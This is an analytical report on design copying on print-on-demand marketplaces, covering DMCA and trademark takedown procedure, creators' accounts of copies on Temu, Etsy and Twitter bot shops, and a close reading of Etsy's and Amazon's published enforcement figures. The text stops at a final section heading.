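# Design copying on print-on-demand platforms and the limits of takedown enforcement

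## How print-on-demand selling and takedown notices work

In print-on-demand (POD) selling, a company prints an image on a shirt, mug or poster only after a customer orders it. Almost anyone can supply the image. The platform, the company that hosts the listings, asks the uploader for no stock and usually no money up front, so a person can put a design on sale in minutes, including someone else's. The usual remedy for copying is a takedown notice, in which the copyright or trademark owner formally asks the platform to remove particular listings. Platforms mostly comply, because US law protects them from damages if they do. Even so, Jimmy Toy, general counsel of the marketplace Redbubble, told Hannah Gadway of the Center for Art Law that the process "can feel like whack-a-mole".

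### From upload to sale

To sell a drawing on Redbubble, which began in Melbourne in 2006, an illustrator uploads it, chooses products, writes a title and search tags, and sets her markup. Redbubble generates pictures of the drawing on each product and puts the listings online. When a buyer orders a shirt, an outside printer makes and ships it, while Redbubble runs the website and the marketing. Articore (2026), which owns Redbubble and the similar marketplace TeePublic, reported 44 outside printing sites, 21 million units shipped in the year to June 2026, and more than 10,000 new designs a day. Its approval process for artists runs entirely on AI.

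The illustrator's share of each sale is small. Redbubble's *How is my payment calculated?* gives the example of a T-shirt with a base price of $20, which covers Redbubble's service fee and the printer's charge. A 20% markup adds $4 for the artist, and the buyer pays $24 before tax. The default markup is now 10%, or $2 on this shirt. Redbubble then deducts an account fee of 50% of monthly earnings from artists in its Standard tier, 20% from Premium and nothing from Pro, up to a cap of $150 a month. It also takes half of an artist's earnings from the part of a markup above 20%. A Standard artist on the default markup therefore keeps $1 of a $22 shirt. Redbubble and the printer get the other $21, even if the uploader copied the design.

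Articore's accounts show roughly the same division across the whole company. Creators' revenue was A$54.0 million, about 13% of the A$408.5 million total. About 44% of total revenue went on the direct costs of sales, mainly printing and shipping. The remaining 43% was gross profit, of which Articore spent A$74.5 million on advertising. The 468,000 artists who sold anything on Redbubble kept A$20.9 million after account fees, an average of about A$45 each for the year.

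Most designs sell nothing. Articore's catalogue holds over 75 million designs, and about 4.9 million of them sold at least once on its two main marketplaces that year. This is discouraging for honest artists but hardly matters to copiers, because an unsold listing costs nothing and a few designs that sell well can make up for hundreds that don't.

Like Redbubble, Zazzle and Merch by Amazon host the listing, arrange the printing and pay the uploader a share. Printful and Printify, by contrast, are printing services, and the seller finds customers elsewhere, typically through an Etsy shop or a website built with Shopify. The buyer pays the seller, and the order passes automatically to the printing service, which bills the seller for the blank shirt, printing and postage. The seller keeps the difference, less the storefront's fees.

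This split affects enforcement. If the stolen heron design is on Redbubble, one company controls both the listing and the route to the printer. If it is in an Etsy shop that Printful supplies, a notice to Etsy removes the listing but leaves the image file in the seller's Printful account, where the seller can use it for another shop. The illustrator may not know which printer is involved until she buys a shirt.

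### Four kinds of copying

Suppose the heron design sells well, and the illustrator has registered "Wet Heron" as a trademark for clothing and puts it on her neck labels. Other people can profit from her work in several ways, which the law treats very differently.

An **exact copy** uses her image file or a trivially altered version. Someone saves the preview picture, cuts out the background, perhaps flips the bird to face left, and uploads it. Copyright clearly covers this, because it gives the creator of an original image the exclusive right to reproduce it and sell copies. She has that right as soon as she makes the drawing, without registering it.

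A **counterfeit** is a product that carries her registered trademark without permission, such as a shirt she didn't make with a "Wet Heron" label. Trademark law protects signs that tell buyers where goods come from, so a shirt can be counterfeit even if its picture is entirely new. The legal scholar Michael Goodyear notes that federal law treats counterfeiting as an especially serious form of trademark infringement, with damages of up to $2 million per mark for each type of goods. A seller who uses a similar name, such as "Damp Heron", may still infringe if buyers are likely to be confused.

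A **knockoff** is a redrawn or regenerated design close to the original. If the original shows a heron in a yellow raincoat at a bus stop, a copier might trace it loosely, or give an image generator that description and keep the closest result. Copyright protects an artist's expression of an idea but not the idea itself, so anyone may draw a heron waiting for a bus. A copier infringes by taking enough of the original's particular pose, composition and detail. Knockoffs are hard to judge because reasonable people can disagree about how much is enough, and a platform employee with a queue of notices has little basis for deciding.

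In a **style imitation**, another seller draws a badger on a ferry using the illustrator's scratchy ink line and her mustard and grey. Copyright generally does not forbid this, so she has no honest basis for a copyright notice.

Trademark law rarely helps small artists where copyright falls short. It protects only signs that distinguish someone's goods, and Ghiai (2025) points out in *Print-on-Demand Marketplaces* that artists struggle to claim it for work they never used that way. For example, buyers usually see a heron printed across the chest of a shirt as decoration rather than as a brand.

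### A copyright notice, step by step

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, governs takedown notices through section 512 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code. Section 512 creates safe harbors, which protect a company from damages and most court orders when its users infringe, provided the company meets set conditions. The safe harbor relevant to listing sites covers material stored at a user's direction. To qualify, a platform must register an agent to receive notices, remove material when it receives a valid notice, and act quickly once it knows of infringement. It must also not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. Courts have faced the question of how far this protects a company that also arranges the printing.

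The illustrator finds the copied heron and sends a notice to the platform's agent, usually through a web form. It needs six things:

1. her signature, physical or electronic;
2. the work she says someone copied;
3. the infringing listing, with enough information for the platform to find it;
4. her contact details;
5. a statement that she believes in good faith that the use is unauthorized;
6. a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that she is entitled to act for the owner.

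The perjury clause covers her authority to act, not her claim that the listing infringes. Anyone who knowingly and materially misrepresents that something infringes faces civil liability for the resulting damage. She doesn't need a lawyer or a copyright registration to send a notice. One notice can cover several of her copied works with a representative list, but it must include enough information for the platform to find the infringing listings. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's guide to the procedure, *Section 512 of Title 17*, that often means giving a specific web address for each listing.

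The platform must then remove the listing "expeditiously". The law doesn't specify a number of hours, and the Copyright Office expects large companies to move faster than small ones. According to Ghiai, Redbubble takes a design down as soon as it receives a complaint, reviews it afterwards, and does not ask for original source files as proof. Platforms have an incentive to do this because a platform that removes a listing in good faith is not liable to the seller, even if the listing turns out to be lawful, provided it follows the rest of the procedure. It must promptly tell the seller about the removal.

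The seller can then do nothing, which ends the matter, or send a counter-notice. The counter-notice must identify the removed listing and state, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake or a misidentification. The seller must also give a name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court. An honest seller with a license may be reluctant to give a stranger these details. The threat of perjury has little effect on a dishonest seller who gives a false name and can't be found.

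The platform forwards the counter-notice to the illustrator and must restore the listing after 10 to 14 business days unless she tells it she has sued the seller. Her lack of a registration did not matter until now, but the owner of a US work must register it before suing in federal court. Goodyear puts the wait for a copyright registration at a month or more, so an artist who applies only after the counter-notice arrives may well miss the deadline unless she pays for expedited handling. The Copyright Claims Board is a cheaper forum for disputes of up to $30,000, but participation is voluntary.

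A successful notice removes one listing. If the seller uploads the heron again next week, it is new material at a new address, and the illustrator has to find and report it again. Section 512 does not require a platform to search for copies to keep its protection, but the platform must adopt, announce and "reasonably" carry out a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers in "appropriate circumstances". The law does not specify a number of strikes, though courts have consistently accepted three. A Redbubble account is free and takes little more than a sign-up and a confirmation, so closing one is a modest penalty unless the platform can recognize the person behind a new account.

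The law does not require a platform to act on the notice, but a platform that ignores it loses the safe harbor for that material. The illustrator would still have to prove that the platform was liable for its seller's infringement, under a standard that the Supreme Court took up in *Cox v. Sony*.

### Why trademark notices are different

Section 512 covers only copyright, so it does not apply if the illustrator's complaint is about the "Wet Heron" label. Congress has never passed an equivalent for trademarks. Platforms instead rely on court decisions, mainly *Tiffany v. eBay*, which the federal appeals court in New York decided in 2010.

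Tiffany, the jeweler, sued eBay over fake Tiffany goods that its users were selling. The court applied an older Supreme Court rule on contributory liability, which is liability for helping someone else infringe. Under that rule, a company is liable if it keeps serving someone it knows is infringing. The court held that eBay would be liable only if it knew of specific infringing listings and failed to remove them. General awareness of fakes on the site was not enough, and eBay had been removing the infringing listings it learned about. eBay also spent up to $20 million a year on trust and safety and removed reported listings within a day, but the court required neither.

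Under the trademark rule, a platform must remove a particular listing once it knows about it. The decision does not prescribe the contents of a notice, require a repeat-infringer policy, or give the seller a right to answer. Copyright law protects a platform that restores a drawing after a counter-notice, provided it follows the timetable. No equivalent rule protects a platform that restores a shirt after a trademark dispute, and by then the platform knows exactly which listing the trademark owner objects to. Leaving the shirt down is therefore safer for the platform, even if the seller was using the name lawfully.

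Many platforms offer a counter-notice for trademarks anyway. Goodyear read the published trademark policies of 45 large platforms, including nine POD companies such as Redbubble, Zazzle, Printful and Printify. Six of the nine had a trademark counter-notice, compared with 17 of all 45, and six of the nine had a repeat-infringer policy. This is probably partly for convenience, since most of the POD companies handle copyright and trademark complaints through one procedure. These counts cover written policies and don't show how staff handle actual complaints. Notice requirements also vary in ways that matter to a small brand. Society6 requires a registered trademark because it says it cannot judge the validity of unregistered ones, while Gooten publishes no requirements for trademark notices.

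### Outside the United States

Notice and removal is also the common pattern outside the United States, though the rules are less detailed. In the European Union, Article 16 of the Digital Services Act lets anyone notify a hosting service of illegal content of any kind, so one channel takes both copyright and trademark complaints. Adobe (2026) counted 229 intellectual-property notices under Article 16 for its stock-image library and 215 for its portfolio site Behance. Goodyear finds that EU law adds little to the *Tiffany* standard of knowledge followed by removal. American procedure also influences foreign platforms, because a platform with US customers has reason to want the safe harbor. Redbubble, an Australian company, modeled its policy on the DMCA. ASBFEO, Australia's small-business ombudsman, warns that anyone who sends a DMCA counter-notice submits to US jurisdiction and may face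 a lawsuit there.

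## What creators report about being copied

Warwick Levy spent months of 2026 getting copied designs removed from Temu, a Chinese-owned marketplace where outside sellers list cheap goods for buyers worldwide. Levy founded the T-shirt label Lonely Kids Club in Sydney in 2011. It sells the work of independent illustrators and prints its own shirts to order. Levy has described both the failed and the successful reports, so the case is a useful example of what a small business goes through to remove copies in bulk.

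### Lonely Kids Club

Levy's *Lonely Kids Club* (2026), an article for the trade magazine Ragtrader, reports that the label found what looked like a handful of copies at the start of the year, then kept finding more. Sellers had taken Bridget Farmer's drawings of cockatoos and pardalotes, Claire Harrison's "Get In The Van" shirt and the label's "K Is For Kangaroo" shirt, among others. Levy identified over 100 copied products, many listed by several sellers, for a total of roughly 1,000 listings. Levy called this total an estimate in a Lawyers Weekly interview, Taylor's *The biggest challenges of IP protection for small businesses* (2026). That averages about ten listings per product, so a notice against one listing would have left about nine others selling the same design.

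Levy emailed the marketplace several times and never got a reply. Its copyright form kept closing just before he could submit it, or whenever he switched to another browser tab. The form accepted a long list of web addresses but only five supporting images, and it displayed its limits only after he had done the work. He eventually got it to work by opening the form in a private browser window, keeping it on screen throughout, pasting in text from a document he had prepared, and reporting a few listings at a time.

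Levy says the biggest improvement came when he stopped explaining each copied artwork and pointed out that the sellers were using his registered trademark, "Lonely Kids Club", in their listings. He doesn't say why Temu acted faster on this, but the form may explain it. A copyright complainant has to show what the original is and who owns it for each picture, and has no certificate to attach because Australian copyright arises automatically. If each design needs its own supporting image, 100 designs need at least 20 forms. One trademark registration covers every listing that uses the name, and a reviewer can check for a name without comparing drawings.

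The trademark may not fully explain the faster removals, though. Levy also moved to smaller batches and learned how to keep the form open, and either change would have sped up the process. Kirsty McIntyre, one of the label's illustrators, was reporting copies too, and Temu often removed individual listings by the next morning. The slow part was finding a thousand listings and submitting them through the form.

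Temu eventually removed the vast majority of the copied listings. Most have stayed down, though the label's artists still spot a copy now and then. A Temu spokesperson said the company bans infringing products, removed the listings after Levy reported them through its portal, and added his brand to a monitoring database, according to The News International's *How AI scraping left this designer's entire catalogue copied* (2026). If that database works by brand name, it would explain why few copies came back, but it would also miss a seller who relisted the kangaroo design without the name.

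Levy's count may have the same gap. Anyone can search a marketplace for a three-word brand name, but a copy without the name turns up only if someone recognizes the drawing. Levy was therefore least likely to find the copies that his trademark couldn't remove. After the removals, the marketplace's marketing staff repeatedly emailed the label, offering up to A$3,000 a round to promote the site as an influencer.

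### The claim that AI did the copying

Levy believes that someone used an AI tool to automatically copy the pages of the label's website. The News International reports that he thinks so because the sellers took the whole range of 4,000 products, along with the descriptions, brand name, illustrations and photographs.

That is good evidence of scraping, since retyping thousands of product descriptions would be impractical, but it is weak evidence of AI. Ordinary programs collected product pages long before generative AI existed, and a seller who wants an exact copy of a drawing doesn't need an image generator. Someone who can't program could have had an AI tool write or run the scraper, which would have been easy in 2026, but the resulting listings would look the same whether or not AI was involved.

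The News International's report seems to be a rewrite of an earlier interview, and its figure of "thousands" of copies is well above the count in Levy's own article, which doesn't mention AI. Lonely Kids Club had already published a statement in November 2025 that it uses no generative AI in its clothing or designs and regards the practice as "soulless". That view may have made Levy quicker to suspect AI, though Levy could still be right about the scraping.

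Other designers suspect that companies use AI to choose which designs to copy. Elyon Adede, who founded the knitwear brand Elexiay, told the fashion publication 1 Granary that fast-fashion platforms use AI to spot designs that are catching on, then sell copies in bulk while the original designer is still finding customers. In an ongoing lawsuit, Shein's opponents accuse it of scraping other companies' sites for trends. Designers can see the finished knockoff but not the software that picked the original or redrew it, so evidence about that software has to come from someone with access to the copier's systems, such as a court that orders disclosure.

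### The shirt bots of 2019

Copiers had automated finding, listing and advertising stolen designs before image generators worked well. By late 2019, artists on Twitter suspected that automated accounts were looking for replies such as "I want this on a shirt", then taking the drawing and putting it on sale. In early December, an artist who posted as @Hannahdouken tested this by asking followers to reply to an image with similar phrases, and dozens did. A few hours later, an automated account replied with a link to a new shirt with the image, sold on Moteefe, a London print-on-demand company. Listings on several other sites followed.

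Hans-Jürgen Eisenbeis, another Twitter user, thought the test was clever but did too little to hurt the thieves, so he designed bait that might get them sued. Fortune (2019) reported that he posted an unlicensed Mickey Mouse, hundreds of people tweeted that they wanted it on a shirt, and the bots put it on sale. Other artists repeated the trick with Pikachu, Mario and the Coca-Cola logo.

These stunts are better evidence of automation than most creators' reports. The artists chose the images and the trigger phrase and said in advance what would happen, and it happened within hours. A person checking uploads would be unlikely to have picked an image that risked legal action from Disney.

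The method also helped copiers choose designs efficiently. Most print-on-demand designs never sell, but a drawing already has buyers if dozens of people are asking for the shirt. Copiers used those replies, which would otherwise have been good news for the artist, to decide what to steal.

Artists had little success getting products that copied their work removed. An artist called Luciana told the BBC that a Twitter account had taken her art and was doing the same to others. Shirts that she said used her art were still on sale on multiple websites, and the account was still active, when the BBC published *How bots are stealing artwork from artists on Twitter*. Artists who found their work on Moteefe could not see who had created the listing.

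The bots were still working in June 2023, when Know Your Meme (2023) dates a new round of bait. Users got them to sell shirts bearing a false and deliberately libellous statement about J.K. Rowling. Vice found the shirt still on sale for about $22 and a hoodie for $40. It is unknown whether the same people ran the accounts in both years, but three and a half years after the earlier round, sellers apparently still listed designs without having anyone read them first.

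### Finding copies again and again

Levy's copies mostly stayed down, but other creators have been less lucky. British greeting-card publishers found copies of their designs on Temu, and *Band together to beat copycats*, an article on the card trade's news site PG Buzz, put the number in the hundreds. Thea Musselwhite, founder of the card company Bold & Bright, told Asian Trader that searching the site for her designs to report took a lot of time. Two other designers, Laura and Jack, told the magazine that sites often remove stolen artwork when asked. When a site refuses, the designers' only recourse is to hire solicitors, which they can't afford.

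A designer quoted in PG Buzz's *Temu copying row roars on* said Temu was good at taking down a single listing, but that copies "just pop straight back up" and sellers seemed to face no punishment. Temu told Kelly Hudson, a lawyer who took on the publishers' case for free, that it would check that reported designs did not return. If a seller stole a different design, the designer would still have to find and report it herself. A publisher that keeps releasing new cards would therefore have to keep searching the site.

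Relisting can also defeat the checks that a platform does make. In B2B News (2025), a New Zealand business publication, a commentator named Cain discussed posters that sellers had copied onto Temu and pointed out that a supplier who loses one listing can post the same picture again under a different name. He suggested using Temu's portal and also filing a notice with Customs, so that officers could flag the posters at the border. That works for imports on a commercial scale but would do little about a printer abroad who mails one shirt to one buyer.

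The card designer thought that Etsy would have shut her shop quickly for the same conduct, but sellers on Etsy describe trouble with copying there too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that dropshippers, who take orders for goods that a third party makes and ships, had copied a mirror-ball hat popular with Beyoncé's concert audiences. Sellei, whom the paper interviewed, called pursuing them "whack-a-mole", as Redbubble's lawyer did, and advised against going to court because the sellers are hard to find and hard to beat. She wanted Etsy itself to look for signs of dropshipping, such as very high sales or long shipping times. *AI is just the newest threat to Etsy’s handmade promise* (Sataua, 2026) reports that shoppers were also complaining of copied designs well before Etsy wrote its new rules on AI-generated listings.

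Clothing labels have the further difficulty of proving that they own a design. The New Zealand label Ruby has seen several of its designs on the marketplace AliExpress, according to Craig (2026), in *Kiwi designers face-off with Aliexpress, Shein copies*, and New Zealand brands complain that overseas sites use their photographs too. In Australia, the fashion brand Sabo is suing Kmart and Shein, among others, over 36 designs. Recouvreur (2026), in *Dupe or design theft?*, reports legal experts' view that ownership in fashion is much harder to prove than most shoppers realise. An illustrator can compare the original drawing with the copy, but an argument about a gingham top is likely to depend on its cut, where small differences count for more.

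A registered trademark gives creators only limited protection. Lauren Horn, an art teacher in Texas, owns one for the title of her workbook, *This Is Not a Sketchbook*. When copies appeared on TikTok's shopping service, she made a video teaching followers to spot them. Faircloth (2026), in *A Global Fight*, reports that Horn pointed to which accounts were selling the book, how many they had sold, how their prices compared with what her own printer charges her, and the copies' poor quality. Warning buyers takes much less time than reporting every seller, but it mainly reaches people who already follow her.

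Creators sometimes praise platforms. Managing IP's *How Temu helped the creators of Cyanide & Happiness fight against counterfeiters* (2026) describes how Explosm, the Texas studio behind the webcomic, worked with Temu's intellectual-property team against counterfeiters. The article reads as favourable to Temu, and an established studio with a famous title is better placed to get a platform's attention than a card designer working alone. Still, the case suggests that direct contact with a platform's staff can replace some of the form-filling that took up so much of Levy's time.

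These reports describe the same work across several countries and marketplaces, in which the creator searches, documents, files, checks and starts again. They give much less information about how many creators go through it, because reporters write about people who know they have been copied and are angry enough to talk. They seldom write about the artist whose single notice worked, or the one who never found the copies. Some reports also cover the same case. Musselwhite's company appears in both PG Buzz articles and in Asian Trader, so those three reports are closer to one case than to three. *Designers Are Accusing Temu of Selling Copies of Their Work* (Chow, 2024) covers the same kind of complaint for Time, but even a long list of such articles would not show how common copying is. Estimating that would require choosing creators without regard to whether they had been copied, then searching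 for copies of each one's work.

### When the original gets removed

Creators also report losing their own listings to enforcement. *Etsy Sellers Face Creativity Standards Takedowns From Stolen Photos With No Appeal*, published by Value Added Resource, a news site for online sellers, describes an enamel pin maker whose listings Etsy's automated systems removed under its Creativity Standards, the rules on how far a seller must have made or designed what they sell. The maker says the designs and photographs are their own. Etsy took a month to respond to the first removal, then admitted the mistake and restored the listing. Its systems later removed two more listings. Etsy told the maker that the shop could no longer earn its "Star Seller" badge and that one more violation would lead to suspension.

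According to the headline, stolen photographs led to the removals. Copiers often take a maker's photographs along with the design, as they did with Lonely Kids Club. The same photograph then appears in the maker's shop and on sites selling cheap copies, so an automated check could easily mistake the maker for a reseller. This is one seller's account, and a shop owner has every reason to call a removal a mistake, but Etsy conceded that the first of the three removals was one.

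The maker could not use the DMCA's counter-notice, because Etsy was enforcing its own rules and no copyright owner had complained.

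## What platforms publish about removals and repeat infringers

The pin maker's removals would be missing from Etsy's takedown statistics, because Etsy counts listings that break its own rules separately from listings that a rights holder reports. Both counts appear in the transparency reports that Etsy has released every year since 2015, largely by choice. The reports are a useful check on creators' accounts because they cover every notice, including those from people whose first complaint worked and who had no reason to contact a reporter. But they also cover every product on the site and don't separate POD shirts from handmade rings, so an outsider can't tell how much of the total involves copied designs on printed goods.

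### Etsy's takedown figures

The table below runs from Etsy's *2018 Transparency Report* to its *2024 Transparency Report* (2025). Etsy published its 2025 report on July 1, 2026. The trade site EcommerceBytes covered it that week in *Etsy to Work on Letting Sellers Appeal Listing Policy Violations* (Steiner, 2026), which describes plans for appeals and AI-based detection but gives no takedown counts.

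The 2020 row is an estimate, calculated by dividing the 2021 figures by the growth rates in Etsy's *2021 Transparency Report*. Etsy's *2022 Transparency Report* has no figure for shop closures, so the 2022 figure here is calculated from the 25% increase in the *2023 Transparency Report*.

| Year | Notices | Listings removed | Counterfeit listings Etsy's systems flagged and it removed | Shops closed | Notices rejected | Counter-notices |
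|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 27,023 | 404,640 | not given | 6,775 | 12% | 3% of listings |
| 2019 | 33,920 | 470,533 | not given | 13,906 | 15.7% | 4.7% of listings |
| 2020 | about 54,000 | about 540,000 | about 10,700 | about 16,400 | about 15% | 3.95% of copyright notices |
| 2021 | 124,237 | about 1.1 million | 346,408 | 27,979 | 18% | 9.24% of copyright notices |
| 2022 | about 99,000 | about 1.1 million | about 468,000 | about 25,300 | 17% | 8% of copyright notices |
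| 2023 | 122,927 | 1.2 million | 1.45 million | 31,635 | 26% | 9% of copyright notices |
| 2024 | 85,591 | about 832,000 | about 402,000 | 26,754 | 15% | 9% of copyright notices |

Notices to Etsy more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, while the number of active sellers roughly doubled. Copyright overtook trademark as the most common ground for a takedown, rising from 44% of takedowns in 2018 to 54% in 2019 and 59% in 2024. That would fit with more individual designers using the system, since few of them own trademarks, but Etsy doesn't publish who files the notices.

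The raw counts depend heavily on the size of the site, so ratios are easier to compare.

| Year | Active sellers | Notices per 1,000 sellers | Listings removed per notice | Shops closed per 1,000 sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.1 million | 12.9 | 15.0 | 3.2 |
| 2019 | 2.5 million | 13.6 | 13.9 | 5.6 |
| 2021 | 5.3 million | 23.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| 2022 | 5.4 million | 18.3 | 11.1 | 4.7 |
| 2023 | 7.0 million | 17.6 | 9.8 | 4.5 |
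| 2024 | 5.6 million | 15.3 | 9.7 | 4.8 |

Etsy has closed about one shop in 200 each year since 2019, even though the number of notices has varied widely.

The average notice removed about 14 listings in 2019 and about 10 in 2024. Etsy's *2014 Transparency Report* gives 6,997 notices and 176,137 listings, or about 25 listings per notice, and the 2016 figures in Etsy's *2016 Transparency Report* work out to 12 or 13. Few notices are probably close to these averages, because a firm that polices a sports league's logos can report hundreds of listings at once, while an illustrator who finds one copied drawing reports one. If more illustrators have started sending notices, the average would fall without any reports becoming less effective.

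### Problems with reading the table

Some of the columns change meaning partway down. Through 2021 Etsy counted notices it "executed", meaning valid ones that led to removals. Since 2022 it has counted reports it "processed", without saying whether those include the ones it rejected. If they do, Etsy would have accepted about 91,000 reports and rejected about 32,000 in 2023, then accepted about 73,000 and rejected about 13,000 in 2024. Accepted reports would have fallen by 20%, compared with the 30% fall in the published count, and the rest of the drop would come from fewer rejected reports.

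In the closures column, the 2018 and 2019 figures cover shops that Etsy closed for repeat infringement. The figures from 2021 onward also cover closures for counterfeiting, so they may include shops closed after a single offence. That change could explain part of the increase since 2019.

It is also unclear whether the total of about 832,000 listings removed in 2024 includes the roughly 402,000 that Etsy's own systems flagged as potential counterfeits. The two counts must have been separate in 2023, when Etsy flagged 1.45 million listings but reported a total of only 1.2 million. Etsy describes the 2024 total as a 31% decrease from 2023, so it probably counted the same way in both years. In that case, Etsy removed about 1.23 million listings over intellectual property in 2024, down from 2.65 million the year before. If the 832,000 did include the flagged listings, notices would account for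 only about 430,000 removals, or five per notice.

Etsy's descriptions don't always agree. It reported that 57% of notices in 2023 came through its online reporting portal, but later called 2024 the first year in which the portal was the main route. This is a small slip, but outsiders have no way to catch larger ones. In its *Form 10-K*, the annual filing for US investors, Etsy warns that it does not independently verify certain operational metrics. The warning is general, and companies write such warnings defensively, but takedown counts are the sort of number that comes from internal systems.

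The percentages of rejected and disputed notices don't measure how often notices are wrong about infringement. Etsy rejects a notice when it can't confirm the sender's authority, when the description of the original work is too thin, or when the notice otherwise fails its requirements. A notice can meet these requirements and still be wrong about whether the listing infringes. Etsy cautioned that not all of the listings it removed in 2014 necessarily infringed.

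Counter-notice figures miss mistaken reports that sellers don't dispute. Sellers on Etsy disputed 9% of copyright reports in 2024, or about 4,500 if copyright made up 59% of all reports. The other 91% will include many reports against copiers who had no defense, but also some against honest sellers who didn't want to give a stranger their address or decided that a single listing wasn't worth the trouble. Reporters withdrew 5% of their reports in 2024, up from 2%. Etsy takes this as a sign that the two sides are settling more disputes between themselves, but withdrawals would also rise if more reporters were finding out that they had made a mistake.

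Like the pin maker, the sellers of the 402,000 suspected counterfeits could not send a DMCA counter-notice, because Etsy acted on its own flags. Etsy has been adding an appeals process. In May 2025 it announced a trial for single listings, starting with the Creativity Standards, according to EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Tests a New Listing-Level Appeals Process* (2025). In *New ways to navigate listing removals* (2026), the head of Etsy's trust and safety team promises all sellers appeals in most policy areas by the end of 2026. If Etsy then published how many appeals succeed, outsiders would have their first direct measure of its mistakes.

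### Why a falling count is ambiguous

Almost every figure in Etsy's 2024 report fell, with notices down 30%, listings removed down 31%, removals of flagged counterfeits down 73%, and closures down 15%. Etsy credits its large clean-up in 2023, which left fewer bad listings on the site, and more precise detection, which made fewer mistakes. Both explanations could well be true, but Etsy had also presented the increases of earlier years as progress, on the grounds that its detection had improved. Because it treats both rises and falls as good news, it isn't using these figures as much of a test of its enforcement.

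Etsy says its controls became 70% more precise in 2024. Precision is the share of flagged listings that really break the rules. If the claim describes the listings Etsy removed, and a share *p* of the 1.45 million removed in 2023 were real counterfeits, then the share among the 402,000 removed in 2024 would be 1.7*p*. The number of real counterfeits removed would have fallen from 1,450,000*p* to about 683,000*p*, a drop of 53% whatever *p* was.

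So better precision would explain some of the drop in removals but leave a large part of it unexplained. A share can't exceed 100%, so *p* could be at most 59%, and at least 41% of the 2023 removals, about 600,000 listings, would have been mistakes. The 70% more likely describes flags before Etsy's staff review them. In that case better precision saves the reviewers time but shouldn't reduce removals much, because they were already rejecting the false alarms. The 70% also covers all of Etsy's controls, and its counterfeit detection may have improved by some other amount. Under either reading, most of the drop must have happened because Etsy had fewer counterfeits to find in 2024 or missed more of them.

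Precision is the share of flagged listings that infringe, so a company can raise it by flagging only the obvious cases, even if its systems then miss more infringing listings. Etsy's 2024 report gives no estimate of recall, the share of all infringing listings that its systems catch. If sellers had moved from exact copies that name the original brand to redrawn knockoffs that don't, Etsy's systems would flag fewer listings and be right about more of them, and the published numbers would look like those in the report.

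Rights holders may also have sent fewer notices for reasons unrelated to the amount of copying. Some may have given up after searching the same site again and again, as creators describe doing. The number of active sellers on Etsy fell by 20%, from 7 million to 5.6 million, and notices per thousand sellers fell by 13%, less than half the drop in total notices. A cut in Etsy's own effort would lower the counts too. Etsy reported spending over $50 million on trust and safety in both 2022 and 2023, and its 2024 report gives no figure. There is no sign that Etsy cut spending, but the report doesn't rule it out.

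A better measure would be how often shoppers see infringing listings, and Etsy has built something close to it. In April 2023 it began estimating how often users saw listings that broke its Handmade Policy, the predecessor of the Creativity Standards. By the end of the year the rate had fallen 60%, to the low single digits. Such a rate is much harder to misread, because it falls only if shoppers see fewer violating listings or staff get worse at recognizing them.

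Etsy hasn't published a comparable rate for copied designs, and it didn't update the handmade rate in its 2024 report. A rate for copying would be harder to produce. A reviewer can search wholesale sites for a bag that looks mass-produced, but to check a shirt with a heron on it, the reviewer has to find out who drew the heron. Still, even a rough estimate from a few thousand randomly chosen listings would be more useful than another year of removal totals.

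The 2024 report also leaves out how long removals take after a notice and what share of removed designs come back, the two things creators complain about most. Etsy could easily publish removal times because it must have the dates of its notices and removals. Relisting is harder to count because someone has to match the new listing to the old one.

### Amazon and Redbubble's owner

Amazon gives percentages where Etsy gives counts. In its brand protection report for 2024, Amazon said that its automated controls blocked more than 99% of suspected infringing listings before a brand had to find and report them. This percentage leaves out infringing listings that nobody noticed. For example, if sellers tried to post 1,000 infringing listings, Amazon might block 600, brands might find and report 5, and the other 395 might go unnoticed. Amazon would have blocked over 99% of the 605 listings it knew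 about before a brand reported them, but 40% of the infringing listings would have gone on sale and 395 would still be there.

That example is invented, and the true number of unnoticed listings may be small, but we can't tell from the percentage. The percentage also reflects the experience of brands more than that of artists. Amazon's main program for rights holders, Brand Registry, requires a trademark or a pending trademark application, which most illustrators lack. Amazon can also screen for a famous logo far more easily than for a drawing it has never seen. On its *Digital Services Act (DSA)* page, which introduces its reporting on its European store, Amazon describes the same emphasis on prevention and credits partnerships with rights owners and government agencies.

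Articore's figures for Redbubble and TeePublic are relevant to enforcement mainly because they show how many designs would need checking. Artists add 10,000 or more designs each day. If one in a hundred were copied, that would be at least 100 new copies a day, and a person spending two minutes on each upload would need more than 330 hours to review one day's uploads. This is presumably why an AI system handles approval. Redbubble has disclosed screening figures in litigation, where it had a legal reason to show how much it screens.

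Etsy and Amazon can't be ranked against each other on this evidence. Etsy counts the listings it removed after they were posted, Amazon gives the share of suspected listings it stopped before they were posted, and neither reports copied artwork separately. A platform that searches harder for copies will also remove more of them, so it would look worse on a simple count of removals.

### What counts as a strike

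The number of shops a platform reports closing depends on its rules for when to close one, and the law leaves most of the details of those rules to the companies. Goodyear treats the trademark rules as an example of private ordering, in which companies write their own rules. The three print-on-demand companies in the study that have no written repeat-infringer rule for trademarks may well have one for copyright, and could apply it to trademark complaints in practice.

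A "three strikes" policy can mean different things depending on what the platform counts. If a seller has copied twelve of the illustrator's drawings and she reports them all in one notice, the seller gets one strike and keeps the shop on a platform that counts notices, but loses it that day on one that counts listings. Under the first rule, she might do better to report one drawing a week, although platforms' bulk-reporting tools encourage her to report them all at once. Platforms can also differ in how they count complaints from different artists. If a seller copies one drawing each from fifty artists, a platform that adds up everyone's complaints will catch the seller quickly, while one that keeps a separate tally for each complainant never will.

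Etsy removed 470,533 listings from 96,876 sellers in response to notices, or about five per seller, according to its *2019 Transparency Report*. It closed 13,906 shops for repeat infringement, about one for every seven sellers affected. If Etsy had counted each removed listing as a strike and closed shops at three, the roughly 83,000 sellers who kept their shops would have lost at most two listings each, or about 166,000 in total. The closed shops would then have accounted for at least 304,000 removals, an average of about 22 each.

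That could have happened, because some shops sell little except copies. It seems more likely that Etsy counted a batch of listings as one strike, or allowed more than three. Either way, six in seven sellers with a removed listing stayed in business that year. This isn't necessarily too lenient, since many may have made one careless mistake, such as putting a song lyric on a mug, and some notices will have been wrong.

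Etsy's reports show about one closure for every 11 affected sellers in 2014 and one for every 13 in 2018. The reports from 2021 onward omit the number of affected sellers, so nobody outside Etsy can say whether it has become stricter or more lenient since 2018.

### What closing a shop achieves

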